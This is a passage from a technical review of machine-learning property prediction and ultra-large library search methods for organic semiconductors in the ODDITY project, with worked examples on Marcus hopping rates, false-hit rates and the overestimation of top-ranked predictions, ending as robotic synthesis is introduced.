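Laboratory measurements are much scarcer than calculations. Among the common data sets that Reiser and colleagues list, QM9 has DFT results for 133,885 small molecules, while one set of solvation energies covers 643 molecules and one of lipophilicity (how readily a molecule dissolves in fats) covers 4,200.

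*Enhancing Molecular Property Predictions by Learning from Bond Modelling and Interactions* (2026) introduces DeMol, one of the most accurate current models for molecules. DeMol combines the usual graph of atoms with a second graph in which the bonds are the nodes, so it can directly represent how one bond affects another. Its developers trained it on PCQM4Mv2, a set of 3.37 million molecules with DFT values for the gap between HOMO and LUMO. On molecules outside its training data, DeMol's average error was 0.060 electronvolts, compared with 0.067 for the best earlier model and 0.138 for a basic graph network. It made these predictions from the pattern of bonds, without the DFT-computed shape, as it would for a molecule nobody has studied.

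For a molecule with a gap of 2 electronvolts, an error of 0.06 electronvolts shifts the predicted absorption edge by about 19 nanometres. That's good enough to pick out promising light absorbers. DeMol does even better on QM9, with an average error of 0.027 electronvolts for the gap and 0.016 for the HOMO, but the molecules in QM9 have at most nine atoms other than hydrogen, compared with 93 in spiro-OMeTAD.

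### From molecules to crystals

Friederich's group has also built graph networks for crystals. In a crystal, it isn't always clear which atoms share a bond, and the pattern of atoms repeats without end. In *Connectivity Optimized Nested Graph Networks for Crystal Structures*, Ruff, Stühmer and colleagues (2023) handled the unclear bonds by linking each atom to its 24 nearest neighbours, about twice as many as earlier models used. They handled the repetition by representing all atoms in equivalent positions with a single node, which roughly halved the size of the graphs without affecting the predictions.

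Their model, coGN, uses five rounds of message passing. They tested it on nine data sets of mostly inorganic crystals, and their models set new records on six. On the largest set, with 132,752 crystals, coGN predicted the energy of forming the crystal with an average error of 17 millielectronvolts (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom, compared with 21.5 for the previous best model. For the band gap, a crystal's counterpart to the gap between HOMO and LUMO, the average error was 156 millielectronvolts. On the smallest set, with 636 crystals, coGN did worse than an older method that uses features chosen by experts. ODDITY may face the same problem, because it will have few measured films at first.

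The model also needs the positions of the atoms as input. If nobody has crystallised a molecule, someone must first predict how it packs. The usual way is to generate many possible arrangements, relax each one to its nearest energy minimum and find which has the lowest energy. This is too slow with DFT for large numbers of molecules.

Learned potentials, usually graph networks that predict the energy of an arrangement and the forces on its atoms, can do most of this work instead. Until recently they had little training data. *UMA* (2025), which presents a family of these models from Meta, says the public collections of molecular crystals covered at most 60,000 materials. Gharakhanyan and colleagues, most of them at Meta, therefore generated about 230,000 random packings of some 50,000 organic molecules and used DFT to let them settle. Snapshots of the packings as they settled gave the team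 27 million structures.

On crystals of molecules left out of training, the medium-sized UMA model's energies were off by an average of 0.84 millielectronvolts per atom. For a molecule of 42 atoms, the average in the data set, that adds up to 3.4 kilojoules per mole, about as much as the energy difference between many polymorphs. The errors partly cancel in comparisons between two packings of the same molecule. In a separate test on known polymorphs, the small UMA model predicted relative energies to within about 1.5 kilojoules per mole. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.74 (1 would be a perfect match) with those from a more accurate kind of DFT.

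This makes it realistic to predict packing for thousands of molecules. But the data set leaves out disordered solids and mixtures, which include many of the films in solar cells. It is also limited to crystals with at most 300 atoms in the repeating unit. Spiro-OMeTAD has 161 atoms, including hydrogens, so only one molecule would fit.

### How fast a charge hops

Charge transport shows how much gets added on the way from a molecule to a solid. To estimate how fast a charge hops between molecules, researchers often use a formula from Marcus theory, which the chemist Rudolph Marcus developed in the 1950s and 1960s. Keeratikarn, Ortner and Frost (2025), in *Machine learning intermolecular transfer integrals with compact atomic cluster representations*, give the rate k as

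k = (2π/ħ) × J² × 1/√(4πλk_BT) × exp[−(ΔG + λ)² / (4λk_BT)]

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, k_BT is about 0.026 electronvolts. The other quantities depend on the material:

- J, the transfer integral, measures how strongly the electron clouds of the two molecules overlap.
- λ, the reorganisation energy, is the energy cost of the change in shape when one molecule gives up a charge and the other takes it on.
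- ΔG is the difference in energy between the charge's new position and its old one. It is zero if the two molecules are identical and have identical surroundings.

The reorganisation energy is the easiest of these to predict, because researchers can calculate most of it from a single molecule. *Materials Discovery With Quantum-Enhanced Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025), which uses it as the target of a search for new semiconductors, describes a method that needs four DFT energies. Let E be the energy of the neutral molecule in its own best shape and E* its energy in the charged molecule's shape. Let E₊ be the energy of the charged molecule in its own best shape and E₊* its energy in the neutral molecule's shape. Then

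λ = (E* − E) + (E₊* − E₊)

A stiff molecule that barely changes shape has a low λ. *Theoretical Study of Charge Transport Properties of Curved PAH Organic Semiconductors* (2025) reports computed values between about 0.13 and 0.19 electronvolts. In its calculations, adding nitrogen, sulphur or oxygen alone to the parent molecule raised λ for holes, but adding nitrogen together with sulphur or oxygen lowered it. A model for ODDITY's kit therefore can't add up a separate contribution from each part.

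Suppose chemists reduce λ from 0.20 to 0.10 electronvolts at room temperature, with J unchanged and ΔG equal to zero. The exponential becomes exp(−λ/4k_BT), so the rate changes by a factor of

√(0.20/0.10) × exp[(0.20 − 0.10) / (4 × 0.026)] ≈ 1.41 × 2.6 ≈ 3.7

That is a worthwhile gain, but changes in the other two quantities can easily outweigh it. With J at 0.02 electronvolts and λ at 0.20, a charge hops about 2 × 10¹² times a second. The table shows how changing one quantity at a time affects this rate.

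| Change | Effect on the hopping rate |
|---|---|
| λ falls from 0.20 to 0.10 eV | 3.7 times faster |
| J doubles to 0.04 eV | 4 times faster |
| J halves to 0.01 eV | 4 times slower |
| ΔG rises from 0 to 0.10 eV | 11 times slower |

J depends on how two molecules are arranged relative to each other, which takes six numbers to describe, three for position and three for rotation. Keeratikarn and colleagues explain that J decreases exponentially with distance and can change sign as one molecule rotates. A slight shift in packing can therefore cancel all the benefit of making the molecule stiffer.

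Graph networks can now predict J quite well for simple pairs. In *Transferable Machine Learning of Electronic Hamiltonians with Superposition-of-Atomic-Potentials Features*, Zhang, Venturella and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the matrix from which DFT derives a molecule's energy levels, then calculated J from that matrix. Their most interesting test for ODDITY used benzene and ten molecules that differ from it by one attached group. The training data included pairs of benzene molecules and each of the ten others by itself, but no mixed pairs. The average error in J for mixed pairs was only 4.8 millielectronvolts, or about 5%, which changes the hopping rate by about 10%. This suggests that a model could learn about parts separately and then predict how they behave together, though the test covered only small molecules stacked in one way.

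The network for tetrathiafulvalene (TTF), a sulphur-containing molecule common in organic electronics, made larger errors. In one arrangement it predicted a coupling of 538 millielectronvolts where DFT gave 332. Because the hopping rate depends on the square of the coupling, this error would make hopping look 2.6 times faster than it is. This weakness matters because many good organic semiconductors contain sulphur.

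Keeratikarn and colleagues expect that researchers will probably always have to fit new models for specific materials. If they are right, ODDITY will struggle to build one model for its whole library. Zhang and colleagues' results with mixed pairs are evidence against that expectation. A test on larger molecules, in the arrangements they adopt in real films, would help settle the question.

### What disorder does to the charge

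In a disordered film, each molecule has different neighbours, so its energy levels are slightly different and ΔG varies from hop to hop. Charges collect on the molecules where their energy is lowest and have to climb out again. A standard approximation from the physicist Heinz Bässler says that disorder reduces mobility, the speed of the charges per unit of electric field, by a factor of about

exp[(2σ/3k_BT)²]

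where σ is the spread (standard deviation) of the energies. At room temperature, a spread of 0.05 electronvolts lowers the mobility about fivefold. A spread of 0.10 electronvolts lowers it about 770-fold.

In a perfect row of molecules 0.4 nanometres apart, the hopping rate of 2 × 10¹² per second corresponds to a mobility of about 0.13 square centimetres per volt-second. Films of spiro-OMeTAD without additives have mobilities of around 10⁻⁴, roughly a thousand times lower. Disorder probably explains much of the difference, though the molecule's bulky shape also weakens the coupling. A model that predicted λ perfectly but left out σ could get the mobility wrong by a factor of hundreds.

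Calculating σ normally requires simulating thousands of molecules as they settle into a film, then running quantum calculations on many of them. The energies also fluctuate as the molecules vibrate, so the calculations must be repeated for many moments in time. *Analyzing dynamical disorder for charge transport in organic semiconductors via machine learning* (Reiser, Konrad et al., 2021), another paper from Friederich's group, used machine learning to make these repeated calculations practical. This gives Friederich direct experience with the hardest part of the problem, although simulating the film still takes far more computation than predicting σ from the molecular structure.

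The Marcus formula assumes that a charge sits on one molecule at a time, which is reasonable when J is much smaller than λ. But in simulations of single crystals of O-IDTBR, a solar-cell material from McCulloch's research, an extra electron spreads over about three molecules. Materials like this are among the best conductors, so the formula is least reliable for some of the molecules the team most wants to find.

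### Where the predictions go wrong

A network trained on DFT results reproduces DFT's errors. One indication of their size is that the gap between HOMO and LUMO shifted by an average of 157 millielectronvolts when Zhang and colleagues switched to a larger basis set, the collection of mathematical functions from which DFT builds the electron clouds. That shift is more than twice DeMol's average error on PCQM4Mv2. The choice of functional can shift the gap further. Neither of Zhang and colleagues' calculations includes the neighbouring molecules, which can change the energy needed to remove an electron by about an electronvolt.

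If DFT puts every HOMO 0.2 electronvolts too high, the order of the candidates stays the same and a few measurements are enough to correct the offset. Errors that vary from one type of molecule to another do more damage to a search, because they cause the wrong candidates to rank highest. Better benchmark scores won't reveal these errors, because the benchmarks use the DFT values as the correct answers.

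For films, the shortage of measurements is probably the bigger problem. For each one, someone must make and purify the molecule, coat a film and test it, and two laboratories may get different results from the same material. Brabec and Friederich's earlier search for a solar-cell layer used far fewer measurements than the millions of calculations behind DeMol.

Models also do worse on molecules unlike those they were trained on. Zhang and colleagues applied their model, trained on QM9, to melatonin, which is about twice the size of a typical QM9 molecule. The error was 0.10 electronvolts for the HOMO and 0.18 for the LUMO, compared with an average of about 0.02 for each on QM9. This is only one molecule, but most organic semiconductors are even larger than melatonin. Gharakhanyan and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their own results, that their test crystals closely resemble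 the training data.

ODDITY builds its molecules from a shared kit of parts, which should make predictions for single molecules much more reliable. If the team calculated the properties of 10,000 random three-block molecules from a kit of 2,000 blocks and 200 side chains, each block would appear about 15 times and each side chain about 50 times. Every later candidate would be a new combination of parts already covered by those calculations. This would help less with packing, where a small change to one part can rearrange the whole solid. In a search of a trillion molecules, even uncommon errors would produce many false hits.

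### Getting more from scarce data

In transfer learning, a model first trains on plentiful data and then uses what it has learned on a related task with little data. *Quantum optoelectronics in semiconductor solar cell materials and devices* (2026) describes a version for organic solar cells. A graph network trained on many DFT results predicts a molecule's properties, and a second model, trained on a set of real devices, uses those properties to predict the cell's efficiency. The second model has less to learn because it doesn't have to learn the quantum mechanics from scratch. However, it can account for how molecules pack only to the extent that packing follows from the properties of single molecules.

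Gharakhanyan and colleagues provide some evidence on what transfers from molecules to crystals by comparing models trained on their crystals with models trained on OMol25, a large collection of calculations on molecules. The UMA models ranked polymorphs best when they used what they had learned from crystals, but the molecular data gave better predictions of how much space the molecules take up, so both kinds of data seem useful. According to *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (2025), OMol25 also includes HOMO energies and gaps, so ODDITY could start from it instead of calculating everything from scratch.

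Active learning reduces the amount of data a model needs by choosing the most informative examples. Researchers calculate or measure the properties of the molecules that the model predicts will give the best results or the most new information, then retrain the model with the new data. *Citrine Informatics* (2026), a review of a company's software, describes how Antono and colleagues used this approach to look for hole-transport semiconductors with high mobility. The sets they searched included one of 130,000 candidates, and they ran computationally demanding quantum simulations only on the molecules the software selected. The review reports that they found better semiconductors than any in their small starting set. They checked this with simulations rather than by testing a film, and the company has an interest in a favorable result.

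Neither method corrects DFT's own errors, but researchers can recalculate the best candidates with a more accurate method. *Efficient Screening of Organic Singlet Fission Molecules Using Graph Neural Networks* (2026) did this in a search for molecules that can turn one absorbed photon into two excited states. A graph network screened more than 20 million molecules, and the researchers then checked promising ones that looked easy to make with GW-BSE, a slower method that handles excited electrons better than ordinary DFT. This catches molecules that look better than they are, but it can't recover good ones that the network has already rejected.

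### Knowing when to distrust a prediction

A prediction is more useful with a realistic estimate of its error. *Improving Counterfactual Truthfulness for Molecular Property Prediction through Uncertainty Quantification* (Teufel, Leinweber and Friederich, 2025) compared several ways to estimate this error. One of the best methods trains three networks on different random samples of the data, and each network predicts both the property and its own likely error. The overall uncertainty combines these predicted errors with how much the three networks' predictions differ.

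They then checked how well the uncertainty matched the actual errors, using a correlation that would be 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. It was 0.64 for a property that a simple formula can calculate, and 0.46 when the test molecules had different core structures from those in the training set. For HOMO energies and gaps in QM9, it was just over 0.5. The estimates help weed out bad predictions, but many confident predictions will still be wrong.

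Two of their results are less encouraging for ODDITY. The correlation was only 0.15 for lipophilicity, which comes from noisy laboratory measurements, and measurements of films are likely to be noisy too. In another test, they left the most extreme 10% of values out of the training data. The uncertainty estimates identified the worst predictions very well but poorly indicated the size of the errors. Inverse design usually looks for extreme values, so the ODDITY team would need to check its error estimates against new measurements as the search moves away from the training data.

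### Finding out what a prediction rests on

Chemists also want to know why a model favours a molecule, both to catch mistakes and to decide which new blocks to add to the kit. Friederich's group developed MEGAN, a graph network that gives an explanation with each prediction. *Mitigating Molecular Aggregation in Drug Discovery with Predictive Insights from Explainable AI* (2023) describes how MEGAN assigns a weight to each part of the molecule and uses the same weights when it pools the atoms' lists, so the highlighted parts do affect the answer. On test problems with known explanations, MEGAN did better than common methods that try to explain a network afterwards.

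It makes sense to explain predictions for a kit in terms of whole fragments instead of atoms. *Fragment-Level Graph Encoding for Interpretable Molecular Property Prediction* (Lopes Almeida and Pöhner, 2026) does this for drug-like molecules by making each fragment a single node in the graph. This made the graphs about five times smaller without making the predictions less accurate. For two enzymes, the explanations picked out the parts of molecules known to matter for binding, at 1.5 and 3.2 times the rate expected by chance. That is a modest success, so a chemist should treat such an explanation as a suggestion to test.

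Teufel and colleagues studied counterfactuals, which show how a small change to a molecule would alter the prediction. They made every possible change of one atom or bond, selected the ten with the largest predicted effects and checked them against the true values. With the three-network method, about 95% of these passed a test of whether the change had a real effect, and discarding the uncertain ones raised the share by about five percentage points. But these results are for the property that a formula can calculate, which is an easy case.

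Nobody can check a film's properties with a formula. If a model predicts that a different side chain will double the mobility, its explanation may not show whether the change would work through the packing, the disorder or the molecule itself. The kit should at least make such predictions easy to test, since chemists could swap that one side chain, make both films the same way and measure the difference.

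## Searching a trillion candidates and choosing which to make

DFT takes an hour per molecule, which is far too slow for a trillion molecules. A surrogate model that scores 10,000 molecules a second would need 3.2 years on one processor, or about 28 hours on 1,000, so a university computing centre could score the whole library once.

Many search methods retrain the model after each batch of results and then score the library again. Twenty rounds of this would take 1,000 processors more than three weeks. Better models are also slower. Simulating how each molecule packs would take 1.9 million processor-years for a trillion molecules, even at an optimistic one minute each. The ODDITY team will therefore want to score a small part of the library and still find most of its best molecules.

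Most of the evidence on how to search such large sets of molecules and choose which to make comes from drug research. Researchers usually test a search method on a library small enough to score completely, and count how many of the best molecules it finds. The score often comes from docking the molecules into a protein.

### Starting with unfinished molecules

A search can save a lot of work by scoring partly built molecules first. The drug-discovery method V-SYNTHES puts a real block in one position and a small cap, such as a methyl group, in the others. *It all clicks together*, an article from the laboratory that developed the method, explains that the caps are necessary because a bare block's reactive group can seem to bind strongly to the protein, even though the finished molecule won't contain that group. The computer docks the capped fragments, keeps the top 0.1%, adds every possible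 second block to them, and repeats this until the molecules are complete.

In *V-synthes2*, Nazarova, Sadybekov and colleagues (2025) applied an updated version of the method to a library of 36 billion molecules. They docked about 1.8 million fragments and two million complete molecules, which took 38,400 processor-hours, or a few hundred dollars of cloud computing. For molecules made of three blocks, the final selection was 107 to 1,270 times richer in high-scoring molecules than a random sample, depending on the protein. The computing required grows with the number of blocks, which is much smaller than the number of molecules. The researchers caution that reliable searches beyond trillions of molecules may need considerably more computing.

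Searching in stages could greatly reduce the number of structures to score for a kit like ODDITY's. With 2,000 blocks for each of three positions, the first two can be filled in four million ways. Keeping the best 0.1% leaves 4,000 pairs, and adding each possible third block gives eight million molecules. Keeping the best 0.1% of those and trying 200 side chains on each adds 1.6 million more. The search would score 13.6 million structures in total instead of 1.6 trillion. This would take the fast surrogate 23 minutes on one processor.

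This only works if good molecules have promising parts. Nazarova and colleagues found that when a protein had a small, closed pocket, only about 40% of the top three-block molecules kept their starting fragment in roughly its original position. Semiconductors are likely to be harder, because each new block gives the electrons more room to spread, which shifts the energy levels, and nobody can predict from half a molecule how the whole molecule will pack.

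*Factorized Search and Cartography of Synthon-Based Chemical Spaces* gives an idea of how much a search can lose by treating blocks separately. Its method searches for molecules similar to a given one, estimating each molecule's structural features by combining those of its blocks. In a library of 990,829 molecules, it found 63.4% of the true top 100 on average. That would be good enough for ODDITY, which needs a few excellent molecules rather than a complete list, but charge transport is harder to estimate from a molecule's blocks than similarity is.

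### Learning which blocks do well

Thompson sampling also looks for good blocks, but it scores only complete molecules. *A Machine Learning-Enhanced Ligand-Based Workflow Identifies Novel Cryptosporidium parvum Inhibitors* uses the method to look for antiparasitic drugs and describes how it works. The computer first scores some random combinations of blocks to estimate the average score of molecules containing each block, and the uncertainty in that average. It then draws a random value from each block's estimated range, joins the blocks with the highest draws, scores the resulting molecule and updates the estimates.

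The random draws give little-known blocks a chance of being chosen. Suppose block A averages 0.6 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and block B averages 0.5 with an uncertainty of 0.3. If both ranges are bell curves, B gets the higher draw about 38% of the time. As results accumulate, the ranges narrow and the search concentrates on the better blocks.

Klarich, Goldman and colleagues (2024), in *Thompson Sampling*, introduced this approach for searching very large libraries. They found more than half of the top 100 molecules in a library of 335 million after docking 1% of it. The search may not need to test 1% of a trillion molecules, which would be ten billion, because it learns about blocks. In the example kit, 20,000 well-chosen molecules would be enough to try every block ten times in each position and every side chain 100 times. At an hour per molecule, 1,000 processors could run DFT on all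 of them in 20 hours, so the team could start the search without a surrogate model.

Thompson sampling can miss a block that does well with only one partner, because the block's average will be poor. The averages also shift during the search, as the computer increasingly pairs each block with partners it already favours.

### Breeding and generating candidates

A genetic algorithm starts with a random population of molecules and repeatedly combines and alters the best ones. *A Genetic Algorithm for Navigating Synthesizable Molecular Spaces* (Lo, Coley and Matusik, 2025) describes SynGA, which does this with recipes for making molecules. Crossover joins part of one parent's recipe to part of another's, and mutation swaps a building block or reaction, or adds or removes a step. Because every change must obey the reaction rules, each new molecule comes with a plausible way to make it.

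SynGA chooses from 196,907 blocks, far more than ODDITY plans to stock, so Lo and colleagues trained a small network to narrow the choice. In one test, SynGA searched for recipes for 100 known molecules. It found none with the full set of blocks, but 22% when the network reduced the set to about 117 blocks per molecule. To optimise a property, they give each block a score and predict the molecule's value from the sum or average of its blocks' scores. They acknowledge that this works poorly for properties that aren't additive, so they check the results with a stronger model. ODDITY would need that check too, because reorganisation energy, for example, isn't a simple sum over a molecule's parts.

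Genetic algorithms can get stuck on one family of good molecules, and their results don't show whether a better family exists. Lžičař's *SynthonBench* compared nine search methods on libraries with known answers and found that genetic algorithms and Thompson-style sampling did best on docking tasks. The best method found 64.5% of the top 100 molecules in a library of one million, but only 32.1% in one of ten million. Random search found 17.8% and 3.9%, respectively.

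That result is less discouraging for a search of a trillion molecules than it looks, because the larger searches probably scored a much smaller share of their library. A random search finds roughly the same share of the best molecules as the share of the library it scores. The best method was 3.6 times as good as random search on the smaller library and 8.2 times as good on the larger one. A different kind of model, which learns how pairs of blocks interact, did best on artificial tasks that depended on such pairs. It may suit semiconductors, where neighbouring blocks strongly affect each other.

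Generative models produce candidates directly instead of choosing them from a list. *Efficient and Programmable Exploration of Synthesizable Chemical Space* (2025) presents PrexSyn, which takes desired property values as input and generates molecules that chemists should be able to make. If no molecule has exactly those values, PrexSyn can still suggest some that come close. The search is also smoother because the computer can adjust a property value slightly, whereas swapping one building block for another may change many properties at once.

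These models can search very large libraries with few calculations. The program in *Generative Molecular Design with Steerable and Granular Synthesizability Control* searched a commercial library of 142 billion molecules by generating and docking 15,000, or 0.00001% of the total. *AI in drug design*, a review, describes NeuralGenThesis, a model that represents a catalogue of three trillion compounds as points in a continuous space. Researchers used it to find potent molecules that block a hormone receptor. This is the closest precedent for a search on ODDITY's scale, but it doesn't show how many better molecules the search missed.

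A generative model also needs training examples. The ODDITY team could produce an unlimited number by combining blocks at random and predicting the properties of the resulting molecules, but the model would also learn the mistakes in those predictions.

### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation is a form of active learning that uses a model's predictions, and its uncertainty about them, to choose each new experiment or calculation. After a first round, often on random molecules, an acquisition function scores every candidate by how useful it would be to test next. The researchers test the highest-scoring ones and retrain the model with the results.

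A common acquisition function is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate should beat the best result so far. A candidate that turns out worse counts as zero improvement. If the model predicts a value μ with uncertainty σ, and the best result so far is f*, then

EI = (μ − f*) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), with z = (μ − f*) / σ

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a value drawn from a standard bell curve is below z, and φ(z) is the curve's height at z. The first term rewards a high prediction and the second rewards uncertainty.

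Suppose the best solar cell so far has an efficiency of 20%, and the team can test one of three new materials:

| Material | Predicted efficiency | Uncertainty (points) | z | Expected improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20.5% | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| B | 19.5% | 2.0 | −0.25 | 0.57 |
| C | 20.2% | 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.20 |

Material C is almost certain to beat the record, but only slightly. Material B will probably fall short, yet it has the highest expected improvement because it could be much better than predicted. Testing B would also give the model more information. If this were the last experiment in the budget and the team just needed a reliable material, A would be the more sensible choice.

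Graff, Shakhnovich and Coley (2021) tested this approach with software called MolPAL in *Accelerating high-throughput virtual screening through molecular pool-based active learning*. In a library of about 100 million molecules, they found 94.8% of the top 50,000 after docking 2.4% of the library. For that result they used another acquisition function, the upper confidence bound, which adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the prediction. They also searched 2.4 million organic solar-cell materials with computed efficiencies, a task closer to ODDITY's, and found 91.1% of the top 1,000 after looking up 4.4% of the values.

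Choosing the candidates with the highest predicted values often worked better than expected improvement. Graff and colleagues suggest that unreliable uncertainty estimates may partly explain this. The ODDITY team should therefore compare the two rules before relying on expected improvement.

Running DFT on even 2.4% of a trillion molecules would take 2.7 million processor-years. MolPAL also has to predict a value for every molecule in the library in each round, which took little computation for 100 million molecules but would take a lot for a trillion.

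Haddadnia, Chali and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Bandit Allocation for Scalable Surrogate Optimization in Chemical Space*, reduce this second cost by dividing the library into clusters of similar molecules. In each round, their method, BoBA, chooses one cluster, predicts values only for the molecules in it, and docks the most promising. It chooses the cluster with the highest value of

average result + c × √(2 ln t / n)

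where t is the number of the current round, n is how often the search has chosen that cluster before, and c sets how much to explore. In round 20, the bonus is 2.45c for a cluster tried once and 0.77c for one tried ten times, so a mediocre start doesn't rule a cluster out.

In a library of five million molecules, BoBA found nearly as many of the top 100 as a search that scored every molecule in each round. It lost much of this advantage when the researchers assigned molecules to clusters at random, because this spread the good ones evenly across the clusters. The researchers tested BoBA on libraries of up to about 100 million molecules, and on the largest, some versions came close to the full search.

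BoBA still has to list and cluster the whole library beforehand. Haddadnia and colleagues suggest working with blocks instead, which ODDITY's kit would make easy. All the molecules with the same middle block could form one cluster, giving 2,000 clusters of 800 million molecules each. Scoring one cluster with the fast surrogate would take 22 hours on one processor. The team would have to check whether molecules with the same middle block also behave alike as solids.

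### Weighing one property against another

A useful material has to do several things well. The table gives made-up scores out of ten for four molecules. A higher cost score means a cheaper molecule.

| Molecule | Light absorption | Charge transport | Stability | Cost | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 6.5 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 6.75 |
| C | 7 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 6.5 |
| D | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6.0 |

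Molecule B is at least as good as D in every column and better in two, so there is no reason to choose D. B is said to dominate D. The molecules that no other molecule dominates form the Pareto set, here A, B and C. Choosing among these depends on what the material is for. B has the highest unweighted average, but if light absorption counts double, A scores highest, with 7.0 against 6.6 for both B and C. If the material must score at least 5 for stability, A is ruled out.

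Researchers can combine several aims into one score by setting such weights and limits before the search, or they can look for the whole Pareto set and decide later. Saerens, Silue and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Anytime Pareto Set Identification for Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandits*, took the second approach with a form of Thompson sampling. Their library combined three sets of 376, 500 and 500 building blocks into 94 million molecules, which they scored for similarity to a known molecule and for lipophilicity. Only 52 belonged to the Pareto set. In a typical run, the search matched that set except for two molecules after scoring about 0.05% of the library. Random search found none of the 52.

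They measured success as the number of molecules in both the found set and the true set, divided by the number in at least one of them. Their method passed 0.8 within about 30,000 steps. A multi-objective version of MolPAL peaked at 0.28 and then got worse, which they attribute to its focusing too much on molecules that already looked good. But the task may have favoured their method, because lipophilicity is roughly a sum of contributions from a molecule's parts.

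With more aims, the Pareto set soon becomes too large to be much help. If the scores for different aims are unrelated, a library of N molecules with d aims has a Pareto set of roughly

(ln N)^(d−1) / (d−1)!

For a trillion molecules, that number is about 28 with two aims and 3,500 with four, and it is larger if the aims conflict. The team would have to decide fairly early how much stability, for example, to give up for better charge transport.

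Some aims are much easier to assess than others. The team can look up the cost of the ingredients in a price list, so it can apply a limit before running any model. Leaving out the more expensive half of the blocks, for example, would cut the library to an eighth of its size. Stability is much harder to assess, because measuring it can take weeks or months and there will be little data to train on. Setting a minimum for stability probably makes more sense than ranking molecules by small differences in an unreliable prediction.

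### Why most of the hits could be false

Good molecules can be extremely rare when they must meet several demanding requirements. If one molecule in 1,000 meets each of three unrelated requirements, only one in a billion meets all three. A library of a trillion would then contain about 1,000 good molecules.

Suppose a model recognises 90% of the good molecules and wrongly passes only one bad molecule in 100,000. This would be an exceptionally accurate model. It would find 900 of the good molecules, but it would also pass about ten million bad ones:

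900 / (900 + 10,000,000) ≈ 1 / 11,000

Only about one pick in 11,000 would be good. If making and testing a molecule cost €1,000, ODDITY's whole €9.7 million grant would pay for 9,700 attempts, and on average fewer than one would succeed.

But the team doesn't need to find all 1,000 good molecules, so it can set a much higher cut-off. This might keep only 10% of the good molecules but let through just one in 100 million of the bad ones. The list would then contain 100 good molecules and about 10,000 bad ones, so roughly one pick in 100 would be good. How much a stricter cut-off helps depends on whether the highest scores mostly belong to good molecules or to bad ones that the model has badly overrated.

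A second, slower calculation can also remove false hits. Suppose the team applies one to the original list of ten million, and it keeps 90% of the good molecules but only one in 1,000 of the bad ones. That leaves 810 good molecules and 10,000 bad ones, so about one pick in 13 would be good. At an hour per molecule, the calculations would take 1,000 processors about 14 months. But the second calculation must make different mistakes from the first. If both ignore how molecules pack, and the second passes one in ten of the remaining bad molecules as a result, only about one pick in 1,200 will be good.

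Drug searches have done far better than one in 11,000. Nazarova and colleagues report that 19 of 117 molecules chosen with V-SYNTHES2 blocked an enzyme linked to inflammation in the brain, and that two of 40 activated a blood-pressure receptor. For the original V-SYNTHES, *Targeting ion channels with ultra-large library screening for hit discovery* gives a success rate of 33% among 60 molecules, twice that of standard docking. But these searches counted even a weak effect on a protein as a hit, because chemists expect to improve the molecule afterwards. Molecules with weak effects are much more common than one in a billion. ODDITY could also start by accepting fairly good materials and then improve them.

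### The highest scores are usually too high

Even a model with no overall bias will tend to overestimate the molecules at the top of its ranking. A molecule can rank highly because it is very good, because the model happens to overestimate it, or both.

Suppose true efficiencies average 15% with a standard deviation of s = 2 percentage points, and prediction errors also have a standard deviation of e = 2 points. If both follow bell curves and are unrelated, the predictions have a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²) = 2.8 points. The highest of a trillion predictions will be about seven standard deviations above the average, at 35%, which exceeds the theoretical limit of about 33%.

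The expected true value for a molecule with prediction p is

15 + [s² / (s² + e²)] × (p − 15)

Here the fraction is one half, so the molecule with the highest prediction should have a true efficiency of about 25%. The best molecule in the library would reach about 29%, but it probably wouldn't be that one. Real efficiencies don't follow a bell curve this far from the average, so the exact numbers mean little. But the overestimate grows with the size of both the library and the errors.

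Scaling every prediction back by the same fraction gives more realistic numbers but leaves the ranking unchanged. Scaling back the less certain predictions more can change the ranking. For example, a prediction of 24% with an error spread of 1 point shrinks to 22.2%, while a prediction of 26% with a spread of 3 points shrinks to 18.4%. This correction needs trustworthy uncertainty estimates. In Teufel and colleagues' tests, estimated and actual errors matched only moderately well, so the team probably shouldn't expect too much from it.

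Genetic algorithms and generative models can make the problem worse because they keep moving towards structures that score well, including some whose properties the surrogate predicts very badly. The best protection is to regularly recalculate or measure some of the top candidates and retrain the surrogate before its errors send the search far in the wrong direction.

### Learning from the failures

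Graff and colleagues tested how much it helps to choose molecules in repeated rounds. In a library of 2.1 million molecules, their best model found 97.6% of the top 1,000 scores when it chose molecules in five batches after a random start, and 92.7% when it chose the same number all at once. The gap was larger for their two simpler models. The benefit could be greater for ODDITY, because the team will start with very few measurements of films and will have more to learn from each batch.

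A failed molecule can be especially informative in a library built from a kit. Suppose the team makes 100 top-ranked molecules and 80 fail, nearly all because of one side chain that disrupts packing. Removing that side chain would shrink the library by only 1/200 but could eliminate most of the false hits. The team should also make a few randomly chosen molecules in each round, because testing only top-ranked ones would never reveal the good molecules that the model ranks too low.

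The number of experiments is still a severe limit. *Sample Efficiency Matters* (2022) compared methods for designing molecules and concluded that none could solve a design problem with a realistic number of experiments, in the hundreds. Newer methods are better, but most of the successes described here relied on thousands or millions of calculated scores. ODDITY will probably need two loops, a fast one that searches with calculations and a slow one that corrects those calculations with measurements. If the slow loop can test only 100 molecules a month, it will produce at most 7,200 results in six years.

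## Making and testing the chosen materials with robots

The search can improve only as fast as the team makes molecules and tests them in devices. Brabec's groups have spent years automating this work. Their goal is a self-driving laboratory, in which robots run experiments and software chooses the next ones.

The best-documented robots are in Erlangen, at Brabec's institute at FAU, i-MEET, and the Helmholtz Institute Erlangen-Nürnberg (HI ERN), a branch of Forschungszentrum Jülich. HI ERN's *High Throughput Materials and Devices for PV* describes a fully automated line that synthesises materials, prepares inks, coats films, adds electrodes and characterises up to 96 samples in parallel. The line is centred on AMANDA, the Autonomous Materials and Device Application Platform.

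### From an order to a pure powder

For example, if the search picks a hole-transport material made of three blocks and one type of side chain, the software sends the robot an order listing the parts, the amounts and the reaction conditions.

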